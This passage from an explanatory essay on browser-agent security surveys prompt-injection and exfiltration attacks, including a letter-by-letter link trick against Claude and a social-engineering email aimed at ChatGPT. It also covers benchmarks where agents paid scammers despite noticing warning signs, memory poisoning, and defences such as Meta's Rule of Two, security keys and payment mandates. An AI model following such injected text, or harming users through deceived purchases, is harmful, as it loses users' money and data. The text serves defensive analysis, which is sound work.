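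Blocking every way to send data out can be difficult. A rule limited Claude's chatbot to web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't get it to put private data into a new address. But the chatbot could also follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by following the links one letter at a time. The sequence of page visits spelled out the user's name. The attack also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic later removed Claude's ability to follow links on pages it had opened.

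Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions that do harm without sending data anywhere. It takes its name and inspiration from Chromium's rule for dangerous code. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
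- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision, either by a person or by another reliable check.

Consider an agent that buys a phone charger from a shop where the user is logged in. It reads descriptions and reviews written by strangers. The account gives it access to the user's address, past orders and saved card. Placing the order changes something. The agent therefore has all three properties, and removing any of them leaves part of the work to the user:

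| Property removed | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Orders an item the user has specified, without reading the shop's pages | Reads the listings and chooses the charger |
| Private data | Searches the shop while logged out | Logs in and buys the charger |
| Power to change anything | Recommends a charger | Places the order |

Meta allows an agent to start a new session with an empty context, so a designer might put the search and the purchase in separate sessions. But the agent would still have to read the seller's page while logged in to order the charger, and strangers' text would already have influenced its choice in the first session. Unless the shop provides a way to order without reading that page, the designer has to add a supervisor. Meta does this in its example of a travel assistant, which needs human confirmation before it makes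 a reservation or pays a deposit.

A programmer can comply with Chromium's rule by rewriting an image decoder in a safer language, and it will still decode every image. An agent's designer can't make an equivalent change, because the task consists of reading the listings, using the account and placing the order.

The Rule of Two at least reduces the number of decisions. A single confirmation before payment, showing the item and the price, is much more likely to get the user's attention than a prompt for every click. But Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly, and that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective when agents work in the background. It hopes that other models might eventually supervise such agents, but those models' error rates would then be a problem again.

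The rule can also permit too much. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent without private data counts as safe under the rule even if it takes untrustworthy input and can change things. An attacker could still use such an agent to, for example, post abuse on a public forum. Willison conceded that an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

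Somebody also has to interpret the three properties. Meta counts an email agent as unable to communicate externally if it can write only to trusted recipients. That seems reasonable, but somebody has to decide which recipients to trust, and the answer may depend on the task.

### Can anyone prove that a policy matches a request?

Existing systems usually have a language model translate the user's request into a policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that they have no procedure for validating the policy.

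The paper proposes that a translation is correct if the policy permits exactly the actions that the request permits in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the request is in ordinary language and may have several meanings. An automated checker would also have to interpret the request, and could make the same kind of mistake as the translator.

The paper divides the problem into three parts. The system needs definitions for whatever the user leaves vague, such as which websites are "trusted". It may need to restrict how people write requests or policies, so that a checker can compare them more reliably. The translator should also have a limit on how far its policy can depart from the request, and that limit has to hold as the task changes.

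A formal policy language would help with some of this. In the GitLab example, a program could detect that adding permission to read issue 745 for the summary leaves the old permission to comment in place, and the system could then remove the comment permission. Christodorescu and colleagues want policy languages that support such reasoning. But none of the 21 proposed systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed combines a formal policy with dependable enforcement and little work for the user, and none comes with a proof that its enforcement is correct.

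Even with correct enforcement, the programmer's first request would remain ambiguous. Someone who writes "Comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" might expect the agent to close the issue as well, or might want a colleague to check the work first. A program can prove that a policy prevents the agent from closing the issue, but it can't prove that the programmer wanted the issue left open.

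## What harm can a fooled agent do within its permissions?

Even if someone could prove that a policy permits exactly what the user meant, and the browser enforced it perfectly, an attacker who fooled the agent could still get it to take any action the policy permits. Containment limits the damage to the most harmful action the policy allows, so its value depends on how harmful that action is.

A compromised renderer, acting within its permissions, can do almost no harm beyond its own site, which the attacker usually controls already. An agent's permissions include whatever the user asked for, such as making a purchase, messaging a colleague or writing a report that someone will rely on. The attacker couldn't do these things alone, because they require the user's money or name. An agent that can make purchases therefore fails Bernstein's test, however tightly its designers confine it.

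### A $20 suitcase for $120

A user asks an agent to buy a well-reviewed cabin suitcase. The user sets a limit of $150 and allows the agent to buy from only one online shop, where independent sellers list their goods. One seller offers a bag worth $20 for $120 and has filled its page with fake reviews. The page contains no hidden instructions. The agent compares several bags, finds that this one has the best reviews and decides to buy it.

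Assume that the browser combines several of the protections from the earlier sections:

1. The shop is on the list of origins where the agent may read and click, so the agent can open the page and fill the cart.
2. A monitor like ceLLMate intercepts the order. The total is $120 and this is the first order, so the monitor lets it through.
3. A planning model wrote the agent's plan before any model read the shop's pages. The plan includes buying the bag with the best reviews, so the purchase follows the plan.
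4. A critic model that can't see the page receives a description of the action, "buy a cabin suitcase for $120", and agrees that it serves the user's goal.
5. The browser shows the user the item and the price. The user sees a suitcase within the budget and approves.

Every check works as intended, and the user loses $100. A stricter system could refuse the order because the choice of bag depends on text written by strangers, but it would also refuse honest sellers' bags, since the same is true of every bag in the shop.

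Now suppose the seller also hides instructions in the page that hijack the agent. Following them, the agent tries to search the user's email for bank statements. The browser blocks this because the webmail site isn't on the list for this task. The agent then tries to change the email address on the user's shop account, which could let the seller take over the account. The monitor blocks that request because the rules allow an order but no changes to the account. It also blocks a second order. The seller can still raise the price of the bag to $150.

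These restrictions limit the user's loss to the $150 they were prepared to spend, when they might otherwise have lost the contents of an inbox and control of an account. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't stop the fraud the seller planned from the start.

The limit also applies to each user separately, so a seller who fools 10,000 agents in this way can take $1 million more than the bags are worth without any agent exceeding its limit.

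### Dark patterns

The suitcase example is invented, but researchers have tested how often agents fall for pages that mislead them without giving them instructions. Some tests use *dark patterns*, page designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer protection networks in other countries found at least one possible dark pattern in nearly 76 percent of the websites and apps it examined.

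Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built four websites: a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal. They could switch 14 dark patterns on or off. In one, the shop adds a warranty to the cart without asking, and the researchers counted the agent as deceived if it checked out without removing it. They ran six agents using GPT-4o through 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern, three times each.

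The agents fell for the dark pattern 41 percent of the time on average, but they differed greatly:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no dark pattern | Fell for a single dark pattern |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse | 76.3% | 69.3% |
| Skyvern | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| DoBrowser | 73.1% | 46.2% |
| VisualWebArena | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| WebArena | 30.8% | 14.9% |

The sixth agent, Agent-E, had the lowest rate, at 12.1 percent. The low rates mostly reflect a lack of ability rather than caution. The researchers watched 50 recordings in which a weak agent had avoided the trap and also failed its task, and most of these agents had got stuck or had never reached the trap.

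Changing the model didn't solve the problem. Across three of the agents, the average rate of falling for dark patterns was 51.3 percent with GPT-4o, 53.8 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.8 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Warnings helped somewhat, but when Ersoy and colleagues told the agents in a small test exactly which dark pattern to expect and how to avoid it, the agents still fell for it 43 percent of the time.

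Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tried a cruder trick in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*. They raised the checkout total to 120 percent of the correct amount without changing the item prices. All five models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, went ahead every time they reached the checkout. The researchers then told the models to confirm that the total matched the items, shipping and taxes, and to stop if it didn't. GPT-5.1 still went ahead every time, and the others did so in 75 to 90 percent of cases.

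### False reasons for a harmful step

Fraudsters also use *social engineering*, which means deceiving people rather than breaking into their software. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested social engineering attacks on five open-source browser agents, all running GPT-4o. Its 500 tasks involved shopping, job applications, travel, surveys and email. Each page gave the agent a false reason to do something risky, such as a prize, a deadline or a request that seemed to come from a bank. The attacks succeeded 67.5 percent of the time on average.

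The success rate depended on what the page wanted:

| What the page tried to get | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A permission, such as use of the camera | 80.9% |
| Personal details, such as a home address | 72.0% |
| A download from an untrusted source | 69.9% |
| Sensitive details, such as a bank card number | 56.4% |

The researchers also varied how well the harmful step fitted the user's request. Attacks succeeded about 54 percent of the time when the step clearly conflicted with the request, such as a page asking for a home address when the user wanted only to read product reviews. The rate was about 74 percent when the step seemed to fit but went too far, such as a page asking for a bank card number during registration for a standalone website membership. It was highest, at 81 percent, when the task did require the step but the page contradicted something the agent already knew, such as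 the correct address of the user's bank.

This pattern is awkward for anyone who hopes that containment will make up for the model's weaknesses. A policy based on the user's request can most easily forbid the steps that conflict with it, and the agents were already best at resisting those. (Some of that resistance may have come from the wording of the tasks, since a few told the agent outright not to download files or disclose data.)

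In a smaller experiment, a harmful request succeeded more often when the page tied it to the user's task. The user asked the agent to register for course A, and the form ended with the harmful request. The request succeeded 55.0 percent of the time with no explanation, 78.4 percent when the page described it as a step towards registering for course A, and 48.4 percent when the page mentioned course B instead. The agents often repeated the page's explanation as their own reason for complying.

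The suitcase purchase wouldn't count as an attack in this study. Wu, Hong and colleagues exclude cases where the action matches the user's goal and the page contradicts nothing the agent knows. They attribute any remaining risk to the task itself. This definition of social engineering is sensible, but it leaves out the frauds that permissions are least able to stop.

### Do newer models do better?

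AI companies have since replaced the models in most of these tests. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2026 on rebuilt copies of 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops, investment platforms and rental listings. Each copy shows at least one sign of the fraud before the agent pays or hands over information. The team had to add this sign to about half the sites, often because the original victims could have discovered the fraud only after paying. The real scams may therefore be harder to recognise than the copies.

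The agents took the final step, such as paying, in 11 to 35 percent of the scam tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the highest, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 18 percent and Kimi K3 at 23 percent. The agents completed 94 to 100 percent of the tasks on 53 legitimate sites, so the models with lower rates weren't simply refusing to buy things.

In one case, a user asked an agent to book a rental. The website stated that a $150 deposit would go to a private owner and would not count towards the rent, but the agent sent the money. The team found that agents sometimes noticed a suspicious condition but continued because they took the user's request as permission to accept it.

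When the researchers sent the agents to the same websites and asked whether each was legitimate or a scam, the agents recognised most of the scams, so ignorance doesn't explain most of these failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98 percent of the scams, although it had fallen for 35 percent of them while carrying out a task. The other models recognised 88 to 100 percent.

Several of the six are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so larger ones might do better. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *CAVEAT*, a study of online marketplaces that favour some products over others. They built nine imitation marketplaces and gave agents tasks such as buying the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements. Each task had exactly one best product. The agents shopped in two versions of each marketplace, with the same products, prices and facts. One version used no sales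 techniques. The other used eight common ones to promote products other than the best one, including sponsored listings and prices that rose when the agent opened the product page.

Across five families of models, the agents bought the best product 78.6 percent of the time without the sales techniques and 17.3 percent with them. The wrong purchases were rarely close to the best product, averaging about 0.11 on a scale where 1 means the best available product and 0 means one that only just meets the requirements or fails them.

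More reasoning helped a great deal. In the general shop, which had about 70 products, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7 percent of tasks at its low reasoning setting and 90.0 percent at its high setting. But when the catalogue had 2,112 products, it chose correctly at its high setting in 90 percent of attempts without the sales techniques and in none of 50 attempts with them. In each of those 50 attempts, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought something that met the user's stated requirements.

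Every price and description was accurate, and the agents could have found all of them before buying. Buying a mediocre laptop is a much smaller harm than having a deposit stolen, but the marketplace got the purchase it wanted without lying to the agents or breaking any rule.

### Which failures would containment have stopped?

Most of these experiments ran without outside limits on the agent, so one has to infer what such limits would have done. The table assumes that a monitor enforces a policy fitted to the user's request.

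| What the agent did | Study | Would containment have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a website access to the camera | Wu, Hong and colleagues | Yes, unless the task needed the camera |
| Followed an altered link to another site | Shi and colleagues | Yes, if the other site wasn't on the permitted list |
| Bought a warranty nobody had requested | Ersoy and colleagues | Yes, if the monitor could read the contents of the order |
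| Paid a total that was 20 percent too high | Shi and colleagues | Only if the total exceeded the cap, or the monitor added up the items |
| Typed a bank card number into a form | Wu, Hong and colleagues | Only if the task didn't need the card |
| Paid a deposit to a fraudulent landlord | Wu, Liu and colleagues | No, if the user had asked to book that rental |
| Bought a promoted laptop that met the requirements | Li and colleagues | No |

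In the first three cases, the agent did something the user hadn't asked for, and a rule can forbid that without anyone judging whether the page is honest. Ordinary software can also catch the inflated total, because a few lines of code can add up a bill more reliably than the models did. A dishonest shop could still evade this check by raising the price of an item.

Containment would help least in the last two cases, where the agent did what the user had asked. A list of permitted sites might have kept it away from the landlord's website, but only if the list left that website out. In *ScamWorld*, each task begins with the agent already on the fraudulent site. If a user asks an agent to search the whole web for a rental, something has to approve new sites during the search. A check like Chrome's tests whether a site is relevant to the task, and a fraudulent rental site is relevant to a search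 for rentals.

### Harm without any action

An agent can also do harm when it can only read public pages and write a report. Suppose a manager asks such an agent to compare three suppliers, and one of them falsely claims to hold a safety certificate. If the report repeats the claim, the manager may sign a contract because of it. Limits on the agent's clicks and network requests can't prevent this, because the manager takes the harmful action, with full authority, after the agent has finished.

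Even Firefox's AI Mode, the most restricted agent that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested, can mislead its user. It summarises the open page, and a summary of a false page will usually be false.

False information can also last beyond the visit if the agent remembers what it reads. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini and Perplexity Comet could draw on earlier chats about other websites when answering a question. Near the end of the experiments, they asked Comet which animals Alice likes. It correctly listed seven, gathered from past conversations and different test pages. If the user had earlier asked it to summarize a malicious page claiming that Alice likes monkeys, Comet might have added monkeys to the list.

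The researchers call this *chat memory poisoning*. It doesn't need a prompt injection, because the page doesn't have to contain any instructions. The attack on ChatGPT's "Memories" described earlier relied on injected instructions. A model that ignored every instruction on a web page would have resisted that attack, but it could still store a false claim in memory.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner give a more serious example, in which a user visits a fake bank website that lists a false phone number. The agent may well identify the site as fraudulent. Weeks later, the user asks for the bank's phone number. The agent may recall the number but not that it came from a fraudulent site, and the user then calls the attacker. The researchers didn't test this attack, but they found that Atlas confused which information came from which page when they asked it to combine several tabs, which makes the scenario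 plausible.

Containment can help somewhat with memory. A designer could keep text from websites out of long-term memory, but this also prevents the agent from remembering useful things. Alternatively, the designer could store each fact with its origin and have the agent check a bank's own site before giving out its phone number. This works when the user's question has an obvious authoritative source, but not when the question is about something like the quality of a suitcase.

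### Would tighter permissions solve this?

The user in the suitcase example could have limited the possible loss by giving the agent a lower spending cap. A cap holds whatever the model believes, and no amount of training offers the same certainty. If the cap is $60, no order can cost the user more than that. But the seller can still list the bag for $59, which is $39 more than it is worth, and the agent can no longer buy a good suitcase that costs $120.

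The user could restrict the agent to goods that the shop sells itself, which would have stopped the fraud. The monitor can get the seller's identity from the shop's records, which the seller can't alter. But the agent then can't buy from honest independent sellers, and the user depends on the shop. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a shop can steer an agent towards a poor purchase using only true statements.

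A rule requiring at least 500 reviews and an average of 4.5 stars would help little, since the seller invented the reviews. Naming the exact suitcase to buy would prevent the false reviews from swaying the agent, but only because the user would be making the choice instead.

A permission rule restricts which actions an agent takes, but the harm depends on whether the agent's reason for acting is true. In the earlier example, the agent buys the suitcase for $120. The purchase does no harm if the suitcase is worth $120, but does $100 of harm if it is worth $20. The action is the same in both cases, so a monitor that examines only the action must permit both purchases or refuse both.

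To tell a good purchase from a bad one, the monitor needs to find out what the suitcase is worth from a source the seller doesn't control. It would then be checking a fact as well as a permission. A policy precise enough to permit only good purchases would have to specify which suitcase to buy, which is what the user asked the agent to work out.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is consistent with this limit, although it makes the strongest case for outside enforcement. Its stated aim is to prevent prohibited actions and information flows. By that standard the suitcase purchase isn't a security failure, because the policy allowed it. The paper also suggests that verifying where a text came from could justify trusting it more, but warns that this establishes the text's origin and not its correctness. Someone can still lie in a signed review, for example.

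Li and colleagues improved the agent's purchases by changing how it made its decision. Their system has the agent write down the user's requirements and preferences before browsing, and gives it a tool for checking, before it buys, that it has searched widely enough and resolved any missing facts. With the large catalogue, GPT-5.6 Sol went from never choosing the best product to choosing it 80 percent of the time. Similar advice in the model's instructions, without the written record or the tool, raised the rate to only 13.3 percent. The agent kept all its permissions. But the system uses only what the agent finds by browsing the marketplace, where all the facts were true. An agent using it would compare suitcases more thoroughly but could still choose the one with the invented reviews.

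Precise permissions may not determine who bears the loss, either. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for agents, new payment protocols record what a person authorised an agent to buy. For the suitcase, that record would show a limit of $150 at one shop, and the purchase met both conditions. A dispute could therefore depend on what the seller's page displayed when the agent decided to buy, and the only record of that may be the agent's own.

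## What do defenses for deceived people offer agents?

People fell for fake web pages long before agents did. Chromium's designers left phishing out of scope in 2008, but other engineers have since built protections for the people it deceives. The best of these protections work even if nobody recognises the page as fake.

### How a security key refuses the wrong site

Many websites responded to stolen passwords by also asking for a one-time code, sent by text message or generated by an app. Attackers can phish the code too. A fake bank page collects the password, enters it on the real site, and then asks the victim for the code the bank just sent.

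A *security key* is a small device, often plugged into a USB port, that replaces the code. Lang, Czeskis and colleagues describe Google's version in *Security Keys* (2016). They expect attackers to use convincing addresses such as bamk.com, and assume that "most users will fall for this trick". The design therefore has to protect someone who has already given the attacker their password.

The user first registers the device on the real site, bank.com:

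1. The bank sends the browser a random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser passes a digest of the challenge to the device, along with the origin of the page that asked. The browser supplies the origin itself, so the page can't lie about it.
3. The user touches the device. It creates a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which lets others check those signatures. It ties both to bank.com.
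4. The bank stores the public key and a label for it, called a key handle, with the user's account.

At each later sign-in, the bank sends a new challenge and the key handle, and the browser again adds the origin. If the device confirms that the handle belongs to that origin and the user touches the device, it signs a message covering the origin, the challenge and a counter that rises with every signature. The bank checks the signature against the stored public key. A counter that has gone down suggests that someone has cloned the device.

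Now suppose the user is on bamk.com and has typed in the password. The attacker forwards the real bank's challenge and key handle to the user's browser. The browser passes on bamk.com as the origin because that is the page the user has open. The device detects that the key handle belongs to a different origin and does not sign. Even if the user is convinced and touches the device repeatedly, the attacker gets nothing the bank will accept. If the attacker persuades the user to register the device at bamk.com, the device creates a new key pair that does not work at bank.com.

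*Passkeys* use the same method but usually replace the password too, and they can be stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind the standard, quotes a 1Password executive as saying that billions of people use phishing-resistant sign-in every day.

Binding a login to its site applies assume-compromise design to human judgment. The user's belief about which site is on the screen is exposed to hostile input, so the design assumes an attacker controls it and prevents the user from giving the login to the wrong site. The browser relies on its own record of the page's origin, as Chrome does with a compromised renderer. One fixed rule is enough because people almost never have a legitimate reason to use their bank login on another company's site.

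The browser and the device remain in the trusted computing base. Lang and colleagues assume that malicious software on the user's computer could take cookies, passwords and anything else used to sign in.

### What did Google measure?

Google gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees. During the period Lang and colleagues studied, 3 percent of sign-ins with one-time codes failed, but none with security keys did. Signing in was also faster, and Google's support staff estimated that the change saved them thousands of hours a year. These figures show that the keys were convenient, but the researchers found the security benefit hard to quantify because it consists of attacks that didn't succeed.

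A 2019 study provides more direct evidence. Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New research*, report on a year of work by Google and two universities. Thubron, in *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*, gives its size as 350,000 hijacking attempts on 1.2 million users. When a sign-in looks suspicious, Google asks for extra proof, and the study measured how many attacks each kind stopped:

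| Extra proof | Automated attacks | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's own device | 100% | 99% | 90% |

In one study, questions such as where the user last signed in stopped as little as 10 percent of phishing, because a phisher can ask the same question on a fake page. No user in the study who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing.

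Some attackers in the targeted cases belonged to criminal groups that charged about $750 to break into one account. They impersonated relatives or government officials and kept trying for a month or more. But Google estimated that only one user in a million faces such attacks, and Thomas and Moscicki don't say how many of the targets used only security keys. People who choose to use the keys may also be more careful. The zero is encouraging, but how the keys work is a better reason to trust them.

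The differences between the methods fit this explanation. A person can tell an attacker the answer to a question, read out a code or mistakenly approve a prompt, but can't make an equivalent mistake with a security key.

Extra checks also lock out honest users. In one experiment, 38 percent of users didn't have their phone with them when Google asked for it, which is one reason Google doesn't require extra checks at every sign-in.

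### Warnings and refunds

A security key protects the login but not what the user does afterwards. If a fraudulent landlord persuades someone to send a deposit, the key works normally because the victim is signing in to the real bank, whose origin is correct. Lang and colleagues also point out that their device has no trusted display. An attacker who can alter what the user sees might change the amount of a transfer. The user would then approve the wrong amount without knowing it, because the touch proves only that a person is present.

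Browsers also try to detect dangerous pages. Google's Safe Browsing service warns people about pages it has identified as harmful. Parker says that Chrome runs it alongside an on-device scam detector, and that both keep working while Chrome's agent browses. A separate classifier checks each page for prompt injections and can stop the agent from acting on text it flags. Parker concedes that this classifier "cannot flag everything".

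Detection can fail on a page that nobody has reported and no model recognises, whereas a security key works even against a fake site that went online a minute ago. But detection covers some frauds that a security key or passkey can't prevent. For example, a warning might keep a user away from a fake shop where they have no account.

Reversible payments help after a deception has succeeded. A card customer who receives a worthless item can dispute the charge, and the bank may take the money back from the seller. Nobody has to spot the fraud before paying, but the customer must eventually notice it and have grounds for a dispute. That may be difficult if a suitcase arrives as described but is worth much less than it cost. A refund also can't undo the disclosure of a private email.

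### How agent payments handle authorization and disputes

Payment companies are now adapting these arrangements to agents. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls an agent "a potential attacker" and requires ordinary, predictable code to do all the checking. A document for the earlier version of AP2 says that agents involved in shopping shouldn't have access to card details.

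Suppose a user wants a pair of shoes if the price drops below $100. The purchase works like this:

1. The agent turns the request into limits, such as the item and the maximum price.
2. A *trusted surface*, which is a screen controlled by software without a language model, shows the limits to the user, who approves them with a cryptographic signature. AP2 calls the signed limits an open mandate. It works only for that agent, and AP2 recommends that it expire as soon as the task allows.
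3. When the price drops, the agent fills a cart. The shop signs a record of the contents and price.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate, which applies to that exact cart.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment against the user's limits and releases a payment credential.
6. The shop checks the cart against the limits and completes the sale.

A hijacked agent can't raise the limit to $500, because it can't produce the user's signature. It also can't swap the shoes for a gift card after the shop has signed the cart, because the closed mandate would no longer match.

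However, the agent writes the limits. If it has misunderstood the request or already read an attacker's text, the user has to notice on the trusted surface that the limits are wrong, and approval fatigue makes that unreliable. AP2 also forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected, so that it can't make several purchases with one approval. A hijacked agent would ignore this rule, so another party has to enforce it.

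After a purchase, the mandates and receipts can show what the user authorised and what each company received. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is a related system. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes it as a way to prove what a user approved without relying on any one company's private logs. According to the FIDO Alliance, after a biometric check, Verifiable Intent combines the user's verified identity, their instructions and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record.

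Neither system settles who pays. AP2's specification does not cover how disputes are resolved. In September 2026, Mastercard introduced a virtual card for agents that lets users cap spending, restrict shops or require approval before checkout. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Mastercard promised the same protections as for other card purchases. But when asked who would be responsible if an agent bought the wrong thing, the company pointed to Verifiable Intent and did not name anyone.

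PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That rule would help a user whose agent was hijacked, but not the user whose agent bought the overpriced suitcase, because that agent followed its instructions. A signed mandate might even count against the suitcase buyer, because the earlier AP2 document says merchants would use mandates as evidence in disputes.

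### Should an agent be treated like a clerk?

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that designers should protect agents the way companies protect staff whom customers may try to con. It reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, using a plausible story rather than a crude command to ignore earlier instructions.

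One example from 2025 is an email that reads like a routine follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It says the recipient's assistant has full authorization to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. OpenAI argues that filters usually miss attacks like this because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

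OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie about a missing refund or make threats. The employer trains its staff but still expects some of them to be deceived, so its software caps the refunds each customer can receive. The cap limits the loss from a worker's mistake, whatever the customer said.

OpenAI decides where an agent needs such limits by looking for a *source*, which is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a *sink*, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A stranger's email is a source, and loading a web address can be a sink because the address may contain private data.

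OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on the addresses an agent loads. OpenAI uses a web crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If the crawler has already recorded the exact address, the agent may load it automatically, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, the agent has to find another site or the user sees a warning. A list of reputable sites wouldn't be enough, since a reputable site may redirect the agent to an attacker's.

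Like a security key, this check uses a fact that the deceived party can't change, but it is less complete. The letter-by-letter trick that worked on Claude's chatbot might get past it if the attacker waited for the crawler to record a page for each letter. OpenAI also states that the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with social engineering misleading. It was responding to an earlier, shorter version of the March argument, from December 2025, in which OpenAI likened prompt injection to online scams. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw, the model's inability to reliably tell its user's instructions from an attacker's. People can learn to spot scams, but they have to rely on the developer to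 fix the model. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users and makes it seem acceptable for agents to be fooled.

The Decoder is right that the causes differ. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, attribute models' vulnerability partly to their poor grasp of context. In the version on Schneier on Security, they write that people also have an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop and reconsider when something feels wrong. They judged the models of the time "far more gullible than people". Newer models resist injections much better, but they still pay scammers when a page seems to fit the task.

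OpenAI's remedy can still be right even though the cause is different. Chrome confines renderers because of memory bugs, and security keys protect people from misplaced trust, but both designs limit what a compromised renderer or a deceived person can give away. If models are easier to fool than people, they need tighter limits. Schneier and Raghavan also favour limits, recommending that an AI at a drive-through restaurant handle only food orders and pass everything else to a manager.

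The contrast between trainable people and untrainable models is also overstated. AI companies train models to resist injections, with considerable success, and security keys work so well because their designers stopped relying on people to spot fake pages.

The objection about responsibility is stronger. A company that limits the refunds its clerks can give sets the limit itself and absorbs the losses below it. The developer of a browser agent also designs the limits, but the user's money and private data are at risk. In December, OpenAI told Atlas users to review confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". The March argument gives designers more of the responsibility, but its link check still falls back on warning the user.

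OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human worker would have in a similar position and giving the agent the same ones. This seems a good starting point but not always enough, because con artists usually have to deceive clerks one at a time, whereas a page that fools one copy of an agent may fool thousands.

### Signing in without knowing the password

The security key's protection carries over to agents fairly directly. When Chrome's agent needs to sign in to a site, Google's password manager does it without giving the model direct access to the saved password.

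Suppose a search result leads the agent to bamk.com, a fake bank site. The model may mistake it for the real one, but a password manager looks up logins by the site's actual address, and it has none for bamk.com. The model can't type in the login itself either, because it has no access to the password. An attacker who fully controls the model faces the same obstacles.

The user can defeat this by pasting a password into the chat. An agent may also be able to read a saved password once the software has filled it in. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that two of the agents they tested could read masked password fields, though Chrome's agent did not. A passkey avoids this problem because the site receives a signature that works for only one challenge, so the page never contains a reusable secret. Dashlane, a password manager company and FIDO Alliance member, is working on ways for agents to use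 passkeys without exposing them.

An agent that signs in to a site has the user's ambient authority there, however safely it signed in. The FIDO Alliance's working groups are trying to reduce this authority with a standard that would let a website verify that a request comes from an agent and check what the user has allowed the agent to do. A bank could then show the agent a balance but refuse to let it add a new payee. Websites would have to support the standard, which the groups began developing only in April 2026.

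### Which deceptions have no such fix?

A passkey can expose a fake bank site such as bamk.com because the user registered with the real bank earlier, and the device compares the site with that record. If a user instead asks an agent to find a good savings account and open one, there is no earlier record. The agent may choose a fraudulent bank, and the device will register a passkey there because the site's origin is what it appears to be. Agents are likely to face this problem often, since people use them to find shops, landlords and services they haven't dealt with before.

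Software can sometimes verify a claim using someone else's records. A browser could check a supposed bank against a regulator's list of licensed banks, or a supplier's safety certificate against the certifier's database. Each check needs an authority that keeps reliable records and software that consults them when needed.

Many claims that influence a decision have no such authority behind them. If a user asks an agent whether to replace a roof, and a contractor's website exaggerates the danger of waiting, the browser has nothing to check the claim against. The user may hire the contractor, pay into the correct bank account, and get exactly the work they agreed on, yet end up with a new roof they didn't need and no obvious grounds for a refund.
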